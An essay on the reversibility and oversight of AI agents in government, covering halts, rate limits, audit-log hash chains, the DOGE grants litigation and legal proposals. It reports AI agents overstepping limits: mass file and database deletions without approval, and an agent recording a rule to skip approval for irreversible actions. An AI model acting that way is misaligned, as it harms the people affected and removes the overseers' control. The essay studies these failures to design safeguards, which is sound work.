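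Fast halts are technically feasible. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Its monitoring also halts a training job automatically if the model reaches the internet. An agency's queue is much simpler to stop, so an agency with modern software should be able to halt it within 35 seconds too.

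The 35 seconds begin only when someone orders the halt, and deciding to order it can take much longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the benefits software could close 100 cases a second, it would close 3,500 during a 35-second halt and finish the whole list in 17 minutes, before a 30-minute investigation had ended.

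A rate limit, which caps how many cases the release program can handle in a given period, makes the delay much less damaging. At 1,000 cases a day, spread evenly, the program would close about 21 cases during the 30 minutes and probably none during the 35 seconds. Without a cap, even a fast halt can come too late. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covers an allegation that the coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, a halt that took 35 seconds would have allowed about 16,000 deletions, even if the developer had ordered it at the start. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database would have finished 26 seconds before such a halt took effect.

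### Whether agents can undo their own work

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI agents are bad at undoing their own actions unless the software around them handles most of the reversal.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents handle a common fault. An agent instructs another system to make a payment, and the system makes it, but the network loses the confirmation. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and if it tries again it may pay twice. The researchers ran each of 12 office tasks, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer, with and without the fault. Two small open models completed 84 percent of the runs without the fault. When the fault occurred in tasks they could otherwise complete, they recovered only 47 percent of the time. Google's newer Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81 percent of the runs without the fault, but recovered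 only 21 percent of the time if it simply tried again.

An agent can avoid having the same instruction carried out twice by using a method that predates language models. It attaches a unique number to each instruction, and the receiving system ignores any instruction whose number it has already received. With this protection on every receiving system, Gemini 3.8 Flash and another commercial model recovered 97 percent of the time. Recovery was much harder when a fault occurred in the middle of a change. In four such tasks, retrying never worked, and checking the other system's state before retrying worked about a quarter of the time.

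*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to have ordinary software, rather than the agent, handle recovery. The program logs each action. If an action fails, the program tries again, then looks for an alternative, and finally works backward through the log, carrying out the compensating actions. In simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, agents with this program succeeded in 97 to 100 percent of cases, compared with 45 to 90 percent for the same kind of agent without it. Success could mean completing the task or declining it without leaving anything half done.

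In a harder test, closer to what a government would need, the agent had to book flights for three people. The researchers made the third booking fail, so the agent should have canceled the first two. Agents without the recovery program failed every time. With it, they succeeded in two of three runs using one model and in none of three using a stronger one. Three runs are too few to show that the stronger model was worse, but they show that agents cannot yet reliably cancel even two bookings. SagaLLM, a framework from 2025, has a language model plan the recovery. In a scheduling test with no limit on its efforts, the version that Perera and colleagues had repaired carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before failing.

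When the recovery program can't find a compensating action, it also assumes that the original action has no lasting effects. That would be dangerous for a benefits agency, since the actions without one are often the most harmful. The agency should instead block any action that its staff have not paired with a compensating action or explicitly approved.

Other researchers try to return the whole system to an earlier state. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's working context and the software it was operating, while keeping a memory of the failed attempt. A government agency could use this method to test an agent on a copy of the agency's records. It could not use it to restore the systems of a bank or a debt collector, and Sah and colleagues left the method out of their main comparison for the same reason.

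All these experiments deal with technical failures, which usually produce an error or leave a task unfinished. But a wrongly ended benefit registers as a success, so recovery doesn't start until someone complains or a check finds the mistake. There is also little research to build on. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory offered any way to roll back changes. None measured how well agents reverse outside effects after their authority has lapsed, which is roughly the problem an agency would face if a court ruled against it.

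Agents can also reverse work that was correct. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents whose users falsely accused them of making mistakes, and some damaged good work while trying to fix it. Blocking irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut the needless corrections by about 72 percent. A benefits agency should have staff check a complaint before an agent reopens a case, though payments can continue in the meantime.

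### Approval before irreversible steps

AI agents do not reliably judge when to ask for permission. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3 Flash carried out an irreversible mass deletion without asking and erased an archive it had just created. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user told an agent to delete one unimportant file without checking first. The agent saved a note to skip approval in future, "even for irreversible actions".

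People find it hard to agree on when an AI agent should ask before acting. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether agents ask more often when they can't undo an action, using pairs of nearly identical situations, such as moving a file to the trash and deleting it permanently. Three people independently labeled the scenarios. Their agreement on whether the agent should simply act was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

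In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. These should include high-impact actions and those where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records. The agencies also recommend phased deployment, automatic pauses and rate limits, and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency until the technology matures. They advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, which would rule out letting an agent end someone's benefits at all.

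Canada's guide requires a review step whenever an AI agent sends, publishes, approves, spends or updates something, unless the likely impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivial to reverse. Where full reversal is impossible, it suggests previews, human approval and a legal review to identify cases where an agent would be inappropriate. On June 4, Australia's digital agency, DTA (2026), published an addendum to the government's AI standard. Part of it, *Whole of AI lifecycle*, tells agencies to keep humans involved and lists ways for them to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, asks organizations to require approval at important points, including before irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether this oversight still works.

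None of this guidance solves the problem of volume. If an official spent one minute on each of the 100,000 proposed closures, the review would take about 1,670 hours, or ten months of full-time work. An official who had only an afternoon would approve the list without reviewing each case. Canada's guide tells departments to plan for reviewers' fatigue and for the staff that oversight requires. Approving the closures in batches would help if the official saw the results of the random check before approving the next batch, and if the agency's leaders could not turn off the approval step.

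### People, old systems and privacy

A reviewer can restore a benefit in seconds, but the software cannot undo an eviction or a missed treatment that resulted from losing it. Software can help more when an agency has passed on false information. When Social Security wrongly records someone as dead, it leaves that person to correct the error with whoever received the record. If the software's history lists every recipient, the agency can send the corrections itself. The recipients would still have to act on them, and some may have already passed the false information on to others.

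Older government systems are another obstacle because many keep only the current value of each field, and some process changes in overnight batches, so they can't provide a full history. An agency can add a queue and a history in front of such a system without replacing it. But if staff or programs still change the old system directly, the history will have gaps, and a reversal might restore the wrong amount. The new layer also can't supply protections that the old system lacks. In the *UndoBench* tests, only three of the 12 receiving systems recognized repeated instructions, and three others prevented duplicates in different ways. Numbering the instructions made no difference in the other six, which had no protection against duplicates.

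Keeping a complete, permanent history may also conflict with privacy law. The US Privacy Act requires agencies to keep only the information about a person that is relevant and necessary to their work, and European law gives people a right to have some of their data erased. Under Australia's standard, agencies should set rules for how long an agent's memory keeps information and how to purge it, while still preserving whatever the law on government records requires. Canada's guide recommends logging which tools an agent used and when, but recording the values only if oversight, security or program integrity requires it. A log without values can show that an agent changed a benefit but not the old amount, so the agency needs a separate history to reverse the change.

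Programmers can reduce the conflict by encrypting each person's entries with a separate key. Destroying the key makes those entries unreadable without affecting anyone else's. The agency could sensibly wait to do this until the deadline for appeals has passed and any lawsuit over the program has ended, because earlier deletion could destroy the evidence a person needs to get a benefit back. Robodebt began in 2015, and payments for individually assessed claims are not due to start until mid-2028. In such a case, the agency might have to keep sensitive records about hundreds of thousands of people for more than a decade.

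## Keeping audit logs out of the agency's own hands

An agency that keeps records for a decade can still lose them, alter them or leave them out when someone sues. Its staff need those records to reverse a mass action, and a court reviewing the action needs to know who chose the cases, by what rule and with whose approval. An audit log, a time-stamped record of what a system did, on what data and on whose instruction, can serve both purposes. But an agency facing a lawsuit has a reason to withhold the log, because one good enough to guide a reversal will often also prove that the agency broke the law.

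Michael McDonald, the acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), could not say how many grants DOGE had canceled at a staff meeting on April 3, 2025, the day after most of them ended. Any number would be "conjecture", according to the American Council of Learned Societies.

### The missing records in the humanities case

When someone challenges an agency's decision, the agency normally compiles the documents it considered, and courts presume that this record is complete. In the humanities case, the government first produced 27 documents by McMahon's count, or 23 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, to account for more than 1,400 terminations. None of them explained who had selected the grants or how, and none mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT.

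These omissions affected what the court could decide. When McMahon granted interim relief in July 2025, she held that the grantees had not yet shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE had no power to cancel grants. She ruled for them on that claim in May 2026, after seeing the fuller record. The grantees got interim relief because they also had a strong free speech claim, but people who could challenge only DOGE's authority might have had no relief until the May 2026 ruling.

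On December 18, 2025, McMahon found the record incomplete, partly because it lacked a shared spreadsheet that officials from several agencies had used as their main tool for the review. Four days later, McMahon's *Order* (2025) required the government to search the files of every executive agency involved, including messages on any app, by January 16, and to make Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson available for questioning by January 30. About 3,700 more documents arrived on January 16, 289 days after most of the grants had ended.

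The government withheld or redacted about 400 items, mostly as confidential legal advice or internal deliberation. The two sides narrowed the dispute to 96 documents, and McMahon's *Opinion and Order* (2026) required the government to release all of them. In one document, NEH's leaders acknowledged to DOGE that some grants had received no individual analysis. McMahon found that the government had not searched in good faith and that the court had been misled about whether the first record was complete. A White House spokesman said the government had "fully complied with discovery requests", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New disclosures reveal how DOGE actually worked* (2026).

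The ChatGPT evidence survived because Fox had saved the prompts and answers in a spreadsheet. A transcript published by the American Historical Association (2026) shows that he used at least two prompts. One asked ChatGPT to answer "from the perspective of someone looking to identify DEI grants", which revealed what the user hoped to find. Fox testified that the answers helped explain his choices but did not determine them. When asked whether it would be false to say he had not used ChatGPT in his NEH work, he first said it would depend on the context, and later agreed that it would be false. A log could have shown whether he used ChatGPT, but not how much its answers influenced him.

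Other evidence may have been deleted. American Council of Learned Societies' *ACLS, AHA, and MLA File Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) alleges that McDonald and DOGE officials discussed the cuts on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with messages set to delete automatically. On March 25, 2025, a week before the terminations, DOGE had adopted a policy requiring employees to copy work messages from personal devices onto work devices. DOGE noted in the policy that turning off automatic deletion would help, but did not require it, according to American Oversight's *Our Lawsuit Prompted a New Policy from DOGE*.

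### The labor board's missing logs

Daniel Berulis, an employee of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles complaints about unions and employers, alleged that DOGE may have taken sensitive data from the board's systems. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Berulis documented on March 5, 2025, that a large section of logs for recently created network resources was missing. He also found an account whose name suggested it had been created for DOGE and later deleted.

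The board denied this. Its acting press secretary, Tim Bearese, said DOGE had neither requested nor received access to its systems, and that the board had investigated and found that "no breach of agency systems occurred" (MPR News, *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data*, 2025). The board's inspector general opened an investigation in May 2025 (NPR, 2025). The investigation was still open more than a year after Berulis noticed the gap, according to *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted*.

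In April 2026 the GAO published its own review, which used the board's sign-in logs. The review covered only April 16 to July 25, 2025, when DOGE staff were formally assigned to the board. The GAO left the earlier period to the inspector general, so its review can't confirm or refute what Berulis reported in March.

Logs can disappear for innocent reasons, such as a setting that deletes them after a few days. If someone outside the board had held a copy, investigators could have checked whether any logs were missing and what they contained. The copy would also have helped the board if its denial was correct.

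### What record-keeping law requires

The Federal Records Act requires agency heads to document their decisions well enough to protect the rights of the people directly affected. Officials who do government business on a personal messaging account must copy or forward the messages to an official account within 20 days. If someone unlawfully destroys records, the agency head must notify the archivist, who runs the National Archives, and seek the attorney general's help in recovering them. If the agency head does nothing, the archivist must ask the attorney general for help. Private groups generally can't sue over the destruction itself, but they can sue to make the agency head and the archivist act.

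This arrangement depends on officials who serve under the president. The Freedom of the Press Foundation describes a Signal group of senior officials that deleted its messages every eight hours. One member was Marco Rubio, then both secretary of state and acting archivist. The Department of Homeland Security once told a watchdog group that it no longer preserved officials' text messages. The department later called that statement "erroneous" but gave no evidence that it had kept the messages the group wanted, according to American Oversight's *When Records Vanish, So Does Accountability*.

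The Federal Records Act covers electronic records but does not specify what an AI agent's log must contain. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Amendments agreed in 2026 delayed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as deciding who gets public benefits, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to make many older systems comply.

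The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a lawsuit. Under that minimum, a log of Fox's ChatGPT session could have expired in early October 2025, more than three months before the government handed over the documents. The duty to preserve evidence once a suit begins should have prevented that, but it would have depended on the government recognizing the log as evidence. The Act also leaves the logs with the companies and agencies that run the systems, so it does not protect against an unreliable keeper.

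### What an AI agent's log should contain

Calo and Citron note that early automated benefit decisions were hard to challenge because the systems kept no audit trail. In the Arkansas home care case, the software cut an amputee's care hours because the person had "no foot problems". A record of the inputs and outputs would expose such an error at once.

A useful log for an AI agent that reviews benefits would have six parts, each with the time and the account responsible.

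| Part | Example | What a court or repair team could check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The official's request and the agent's standing instructions | Whether officials asked for something unlawful |
| Model version | The exact model, its settings and its permissions | Whether a software change caused the errors |
| Inputs | The wage record as the agent read it | Whether the data were wrong or out of date |
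| Outputs | "Ineligible: earned $2,400 in March" | Whether the conclusion followed from the data |
| Approvals | Who approved the case, when, and what they had opened | Whether a person really considered it |
| Actions | Benefit changed from $900 to $0; debt sent to a collector | What to reverse, and whom to notify |

Fox's spreadsheet contained prompts, inputs and outputs, but the grantees' 103-paragraph statement of facts does not identify the version of ChatGPT. The version matters because different models can answer the same prompt differently. Even the same model can give different answers at different times, so an agency can't reliably recreate an answer later, and the log must store the original.

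The approval entries would show whether human review was meaningful. If an official approved 1,000 closures in ten minutes, an average of 0.6 seconds per case, a judge could interpret that figure without an expert.

A log may not show why a model reached its conclusion. In Arkansas, neither the officials nor the people who wrote the software could explain the system in court. If the supplier has kept the version the agency used, an expert can change one input at a time and see how the answers change. Suppliers retire old models, so agencies would need to require in their contracts that those versions be kept.

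### How a hash chain exposes tampering

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code, or fingerprint. The same data always produce the same fingerprint, and almost any change produces a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each log entry's fingerprint from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so it also depends on all earlier entries.

Real hash functions take too much arithmetic to follow by hand, but a toy rule works in a similar way. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the case number and the new monthly benefit, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

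| Entry | Agent's action | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Case 101 cut to $0 | 0 × 7 + 101 + 0 = 101 | 101 |
| 2 | Case 102 cut to $400 | 101 × 7 + 102 + 400 = 1,209 | 209 |
| 3 | Case 103 cut to $0 | 209 × 7 + 103 + 0 = 1,566 | 566 |

The agency sends the last fingerprint, 566, to an outside keeper. Suppose someone later changes $400 to $900 in entry 2 to hide the cut. The second fingerprint becomes 709 and the third becomes 066, which does not match the keeper's 566. Deleting entry 2 would also be detectable, because the chain would then end in 810.

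The outside copy is essential because an agency that held the only copy of the fingerprints could edit entry 2, recalculate the fingerprints from there on and present a consistent false log. The toy rule is easy to cheat, since adding 100 to the benefit and subtracting 100 from the case number leaves the fingerprint unchanged. With a real function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint.

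A hash chain can't detect events that were never logged. If the agent also ended the benefit in case 104 through an account that the logging software did not cover, the chain would still end in 566 and pass every check. The chain would also preserve an entry that was false when it was logged. A keeper who holds only fingerprints can prove that someone changed the log but can't restore the original.

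Two measures would reduce the number of unlogged actions. The program that carries out closures could be built to make each one only after the outside keeper confirms receiving the log entry. Auditors could also compare the log with records the agency doesn't control. If the Treasury's files show that payments to 100,000 people stopped but the log lists only 99,000 closures, the other 1,000 need to be explained.

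Neither measure would have captured Fox's work unless officials had to use a logged system, because he pasted text into ChatGPT and sent the notices from an email account outside NEH's system. In such a case, the AI company may hold the best remaining copy. In a suit brought by news organizations, a court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs, and OpenAI (2025) objected. Courts can therefore order an AI company to produce its logs, but the company may delete them on its own schedule, and one that depends on government contracts may not want to volunteer them.

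### Who should hold the copies

| Keeper | Independence | Secrecy | Privacy | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Archives | The president can dismiss its head | Already handles classified records | Would hold data on millions of people | Better suited to old records than live logs |
| Inspector general | Separate office, but its head can be dismissed | Can usually see the agency's sensitive files | Data stay within the agency | Weak if the copy sits on the agency's network |
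| Government Accountability Office | Answers to Congress | The executive may resist sharing secrets | Moves personal data to another branch | Outside the agency's control |
| Court-appointed custodian | Answers to a judge | The judge can restrict access | Can be limited to data relevant to the suit | Begins only after someone sues |
| Several keepers | No single keeper can destroy every copy | More people may see secrets | More places hold personal data | Harder to lose, easier to leak |

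The National Archives has the clearest legal role, but it normally receives permanent records years after an agency creates them. Inspectors general know their agencies' systems and can examine them without waiting for a lawsuit. But President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025, so they are vulnerable in the disputes where an outside log matters most.

The Government Accountability Office is better protected from the president, although the Constitution limits the powers Congress can give it. Its labor board review shows that it can analyze logs, but those logs came from the board itself. If the office held its own copy, it could check whether the board's logs were complete.

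Both sides of a lawsuit could trust a court-appointed custodian most, but the custodian would arrive too late to preserve the early evidence. In the humanities case, McMahon did not rule on the missing records until 260 days after most of the grants ended. A custodian could still take over a copy that someone else had already preserved.

Using several keepers makes it less likely that every copy disappears. If each of three keepers had a 5 percent chance of losing its copy, the chance of losing all three would be about one in 8,000. That assumes the losses are unrelated, which would be wrong if one president could dismiss the heads of two of the three. More copies also increase the risk of a leak. If each of the three copies had a 1 percent chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one leaked would be about 3 percent.

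Splitting custody of the logs would avoid much of this. The Government Accountability Office could hold only the fingerprints, which would let it detect changes without seeing anyone's medical history or the targets of an investigation. A SHA-256 fingerprint takes 32 bytes, so one for each of 100,000 closures would take about three megabytes. The software should mix a random number into each entry. Otherwise, someone could guess a short entry and check the guess against its fingerprint. The National Archives could hold an encrypted full copy, and a court could control the key. An agency could still argue that some entries are privileged, as the government did in the humanities case, but it could no longer leave them out without the court knowing they exist.

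## Proposals for prior approval and a presumption against irreversible automated action

An outside copy of the logs helps a court determine what an agency did, but usually only after the action has taken effect. Other proposals would impose a check before the government's software acts. Legal scholars have published two of these in some detail. One would have Congress approve certain AI systems, and the other would require government AI to refuse unlawful orders. A general presumption against irreversible automated action appears to exist only as an outline, with no bill or scholarly article proposing it.

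### Congressional approval

O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026) starts from the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate doesn't confirm every employee, partly because a single employee can do only limited damage. But if a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of department head.

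Under O'Keefe's plan, Congress would first list "protected use cases", areas where abuse would threaten the constitutional order and remedies after the fact are limited. Candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. The law would then ban AI in those areas by default, much as the Posse Comitatus Act bars the regular military from enforcing domestic law without express authority. Congress would exempt classes of systems that pose little risk to liberty, possibly including "narrow" AI built for limited tasks. It would also exempt development and testing, because an agency can't describe a system to Congress before building it.

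To use any other system in a protected area, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal. It would describe the AI model and its safeguards, report the test results, and specify who could use the system, for what purposes, and what later modifications would be allowed. After negotiations, Congress would approve the system through ordinary legislation, signed by the president or passed over a veto. The law could set an expiry date, require regular reports, let the agency expand its use gradually, or cancel the approval if the agency broke the conditions. Federal employees who willfully used an unapproved system, and companies that willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

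O'Keefe illustrates the weakness of after-the-fact remedies with a system that combines camera footage, mortgage applications and purchased data to find possible crimes, obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. A government could use it against political opponents and ignore its allies. Each case might look sound on its own, and defendants rarely succeed by arguing that prosecutors singled them out. A court that saw the cases one by one might never stop the program.

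An agency can now generally deploy a system if Congress does nothing, but the default ban would make deployment depend on congressional action. O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and short of technical expertise, and proposes a congressional AI research office with separate majority and minority staffs. Enacting the ban would be harder. Rozenshtein, who in 2025 briefly suggested requiring congressional authorization for high-capability AI, pointed out that a president can veto restrictions on presidential power.

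The list of protected uses would also have to be short. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that 1,818 of the 3,611 uses in the federal AI inventory were deployed or in pilot in April 2026. If one in 20 of those needed approval, Congress would have to pass about 90 laws. But a short list would leave out most of the actions that have caused trouble so far. O'Keefe's candidates do not include grants, benefits, layoffs or Social Security records. Congress would also approve each system only once, so an approved system could still act against thousands of people in a day unless the law set a waiting period or a rate limit.

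### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in government should be built to refuse to break important laws, such as the Constitution and core criminal law, even when officials tell them to. They call agents that would break the law for their users "AI henchmen".

*Law-Following AI* argues that lawsuits after the fact are a weak deterrent because unlawful behavior by an AI agent may be hard to detect or trace, and legal immunities often protect the government and its officials. It proposes that the government test an agent before using it in a sensitive role and deploy it only if it reaches a minimum score. It also suggests that Congress could make any official action "substantially traceable" to an AI agent void unless someone had first shown that the agent follows the law. A person challenging a benefit cut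 would then need to show only that the agency had skipped the test, not that the decision was wrong.

Understanding the law is becoming less of an obstacle. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in spring 2025, and models have improved considerably since. Deciding what an agent should do when the law is in dispute is harder. The agent could predict how a court would rule, but it might get this wrong if its information is incomplete. Even Judge McMahon did not accept that DOGE probably lacked the power to cancel grants until she had seen the missing records.

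An agent that handles only part of a task may also have nothing unlawful to refuse. Fox asked ChatGPT whether short descriptions related to DEI, a question anyone may ask. The violation was in how the government used the answers. An agent that handled the whole job, from choosing the grants to sending notices under McDonald's name, would have had more reason to ask who had authorized the work.

The president's power to interpret the law for the executive branch raises another difficulty. If the Justice Department declares a program lawful and an AI agent disagrees, the agent must either defy the president's lawyers or carry out an order it considers illegal. Deferring to the lawyers would make the safeguard weakest when the president most wants to act. Following court rulings instead would let one trial judge influence every government agent, so *Law-Following AI* suggests assigning such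 disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

Workshop participants also worried about rigid enforcement. People put up with many strict rules partly because officials don't enforce them every time, and an agent that applied every rule exactly could make the law harsher than legislators intended. Obeying the written rules does not prevent this, since a law-following agent would probably have applied Universal Credit's flawed pay formula until the court struck it down.

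### Automatic compliance with court orders

O'Keefe and colleagues ask, as a question for future research, whether executive branch AI could comply with court orders automatically. In a simple version, a court would send a digitally signed order to the program that releases an agency's queued actions, and the program would pause. This would remove the delay while an order passes from the agency's lawyers to its technical staff. At 1,000 cases a day, a two-day delay would affect 2,000 more people. Automatic compliance would not shorten the much longer wait for the order itself, which was 114 days for most humanities grantees.

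Software would also have to interpret the order. McMahon's interim order suspended the grant terminations but did not require the agency to resume payments on schedule, a distinction an agent could easily miss. A safer design would pause every adverse action the order might cover and let the judge release any it did not cover.

Pausing one program may not be enough to stop an AI agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) identifies six places where someone could interrupt an agent, from the model to the power supply. Stopping the model leaves earlier instructions in force, and cutting off one tool may lead the agent to try another. Perez examined 40 legal and policy instruments on AI and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully specified who should coordinate the halt, what evidence to preserve and when the system could restart.

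The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require large AI developers to be able to shut their systems down. But the secretary of homeland security would give the order, so the bill would offer little protection against the executive branch's own use of AI.

### The case for friction

Some scholars think the slowness of government is worth protecting. Rozenshtein asks whether bureaucratic friction is "a feature, not a bug". *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that a bad order does not produce the same result everywhere because civil servants interpret instructions differently, and that identical AI systems would remove that variety. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that software may handle disability benefits more quickly and consistently but could prevent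 a caseworker from responding to an applicant's actual circumstances.

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) focuses more on the officials who sign off on AI drafts. Polished drafts are easy to approve but still laborious to check, so real power can shift to the software even though officials keep their titles. The paper treats the delay caused by checking and dissent as necessary to keep officials in charge.

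Friction can also be harmful. In *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, Gao calls friction "a pillar of democracy" but welcomes AI translation because language barriers keep people from using public services. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes useful friction from harmful friction, arguing that AI should make information easier to obtain without shortening deliberation. Robodebt did nearly the opposite, since software issued debts quickly while people searched for old payslips to defend themselves.

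These works mostly argue from principle, and evidence from actual programs is mixed. Resistance helped halt the disability reviews of the 1980s but failed at the humanities endowment. Slowing an agency down therefore helps most if someone can use the time to stop it.

### Bills on automated decisions

Recent bills in Congress would give people notice of automated decisions or give agencies more control over AI, but none appears to include a general cooling-off period. The House version of the Transparent Automated Governance Act, introduced in December 2023, would have required guidance on telling people when software helps make important decisions about them, and a way to appeal, according to Government Executive's *House lawmakers join push for agencies to disclose public-impacting AI uses* (2024). The original text of the U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024) would have required contracts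 for high-risk AI to let the agency, but not the people affected, suspend the system if its risks became unacceptable. A committee replaced that text in December 2024, and neither bill became law.

Some European governments are considering how to permit more automation. Handrlica (2025), in *The Dawn of Automatisation in the Administrative Procedural Law*, describes a 2024 proposal by Czech legislators to authorize automated decisions and places it in a wider European trend. An Austrian bill due for debate this autumn and winter would let authorities issue binding decisions that no human has reviewed. According to *No Human Required* by epicenter.works, a digital rights group that opposes the bill, people would have two weeks to challenge a decision, while the authority would have up to two months to revoke it.

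### How the presumption could work

A presumption against irreversible action would reverse the usual burden in court. Someone who wants a preliminary injunction must currently show that irreparable harm is likely, and Perez notes that the Supreme Court has rejected a "possibility" of harm as too lenient a standard. Under the presumption, the action would stay suspended until the government showed that it could repair the harm or had a good enough reason not to wait.

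German law already does something similar for many decisions, automated or not. Under section 80 of its Code of Administrative Court Procedure, an objection or lawsuit generally suspends the decision. Exceptions include taxes and urgent police orders, and an authority can order immediate enforcement in other cases if it gives written reasons.

The table sets out one possible version for the United States. The numbers are only illustrative.

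| Element | Rule | Effect in the humanities grants case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Software selects the targets or carries out the action, at least 100 people or organizations lose something within 30 days, and much of the harm would remain after a correction | More than 1,400 grants ended in three days, and some projects could not be rescheduled |
| Suspension | The action has no effect until an outside reviewer accepts the agency's justification | Funding continues after April 2, 2025 |
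| Burden of proof | The agency's, once someone shows that they are on the list | The government must produce its spreadsheets and prompts at the outset |
| Rebuttal | A tested plan to restore people's positions, or evidence that delay would do greater lasting harm | Officials had no such plan, and saving money sooner would not be enough |
| Breach | The action is void, and the agency must restore everyone and pay each $1,000 | About $1.4 million in payments, plus the restored grants |

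A rule requiring prior approval for irreversible actions needs a test of reversibility. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes, R0 to R4, and its software by default asks for approval of actions in class R2 or higher. Model rules described by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin score the effects of public decision systems from 0 (easily reversible) to 3 or more (irreversible). Such scales are useful, but *Can You Undo It?* warns that an action can do serious harm even if someone can compensate for it later. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that designers should judge reversal by its consequences, and that actions that are harder to repair justify more evidence and independent review beforehand. Under that test, canceling a benefit would not count as reversible just because the agency could reopen the file, if the recipient would lose their home in the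 meantime.

Small harms can also add up. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes that military AI agents keep a running total of their irreversible effects and stop for human authorization when the total reaches a limit.

The agency should bear the burden of proof because it controls the system and the records. If it can't produce a log, the action should stay suspended. British railways used a similar default in 1898. Perez recounts that a driver who ran over a warning detonator and then received no further signal had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

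An agency could rebut the presumption by restoring a sample of test cases within a set time. If it later lost in court, it would have to restore everyone as promised. This would discourage it from promising repairs it could not deliver.

The payment for a breach would use the Computer Matching Act's $1,000 minimum but would not require proof that the agency acted willfully. The payment alone would be a weak deterrent. In the humanities case, it would total $1.4 million, less than half of 1 percent of the roughly $322 million that DOGE's first list showed as unpaid. Voiding the action would be a stronger deterrent, because the agency would gain nothing by acting early. Neither penalty would be enough for wrongful detention, which the suspension itself has to prevent.

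### The value of waiting for information

The economic case for the presumption comes from work on irreversible investment. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when a decision is irreversible and better information may arrive later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, now called option value. Comparing average gains and losses today omits this value, which makes acting now look better than it is.

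Suppose an automated action is worth 100 to the public if it is lawful and does 120 of harm if it is not. The chance that it is lawful is 60 percent. If the agency acts now and can't undo the action, the expected value is:

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12

This looks worthwhile. But suppose the agency can wait, at a cost of 10, until a court decides whether the action is lawful. It then acts only if the answer is yes, and the expected value is:

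0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

Waiting is better by 38, because it avoids the harm of an unlawful action. Now suppose the agency can completely undo an unlawful action at a cost of 10. Acting now and reversing it if necessary is worth:

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56

Acting now is better than waiting when the agency can undo the action cheaply and completely, so the presumption should cover only actions that it can't undo this way. In this example, the agency should act now if reversal costs less than 25 and wait if it costs more.

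The result also depends on how well the action is reviewed during the wait. Without a review, waiting prevents nothing and reduces the expected value from 12 to 2. If the review catches at least 21 percent of unlawful actions, waiting is better than acting at once. But if the chance that the action is lawful is above about 92 percent, acting at once is better even if the review would be perfect. The presumption should therefore be easy to rebut for routine actions that courts have already upheld.

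An agency might not wait voluntarily even when it should. If its leaders count the benefits of the program but not the harm to the people affected, acting now is worth 60 to them and waiting only 50. A legal rule is useful because it makes the agency take that harm into account.

### When delay is irreversible too

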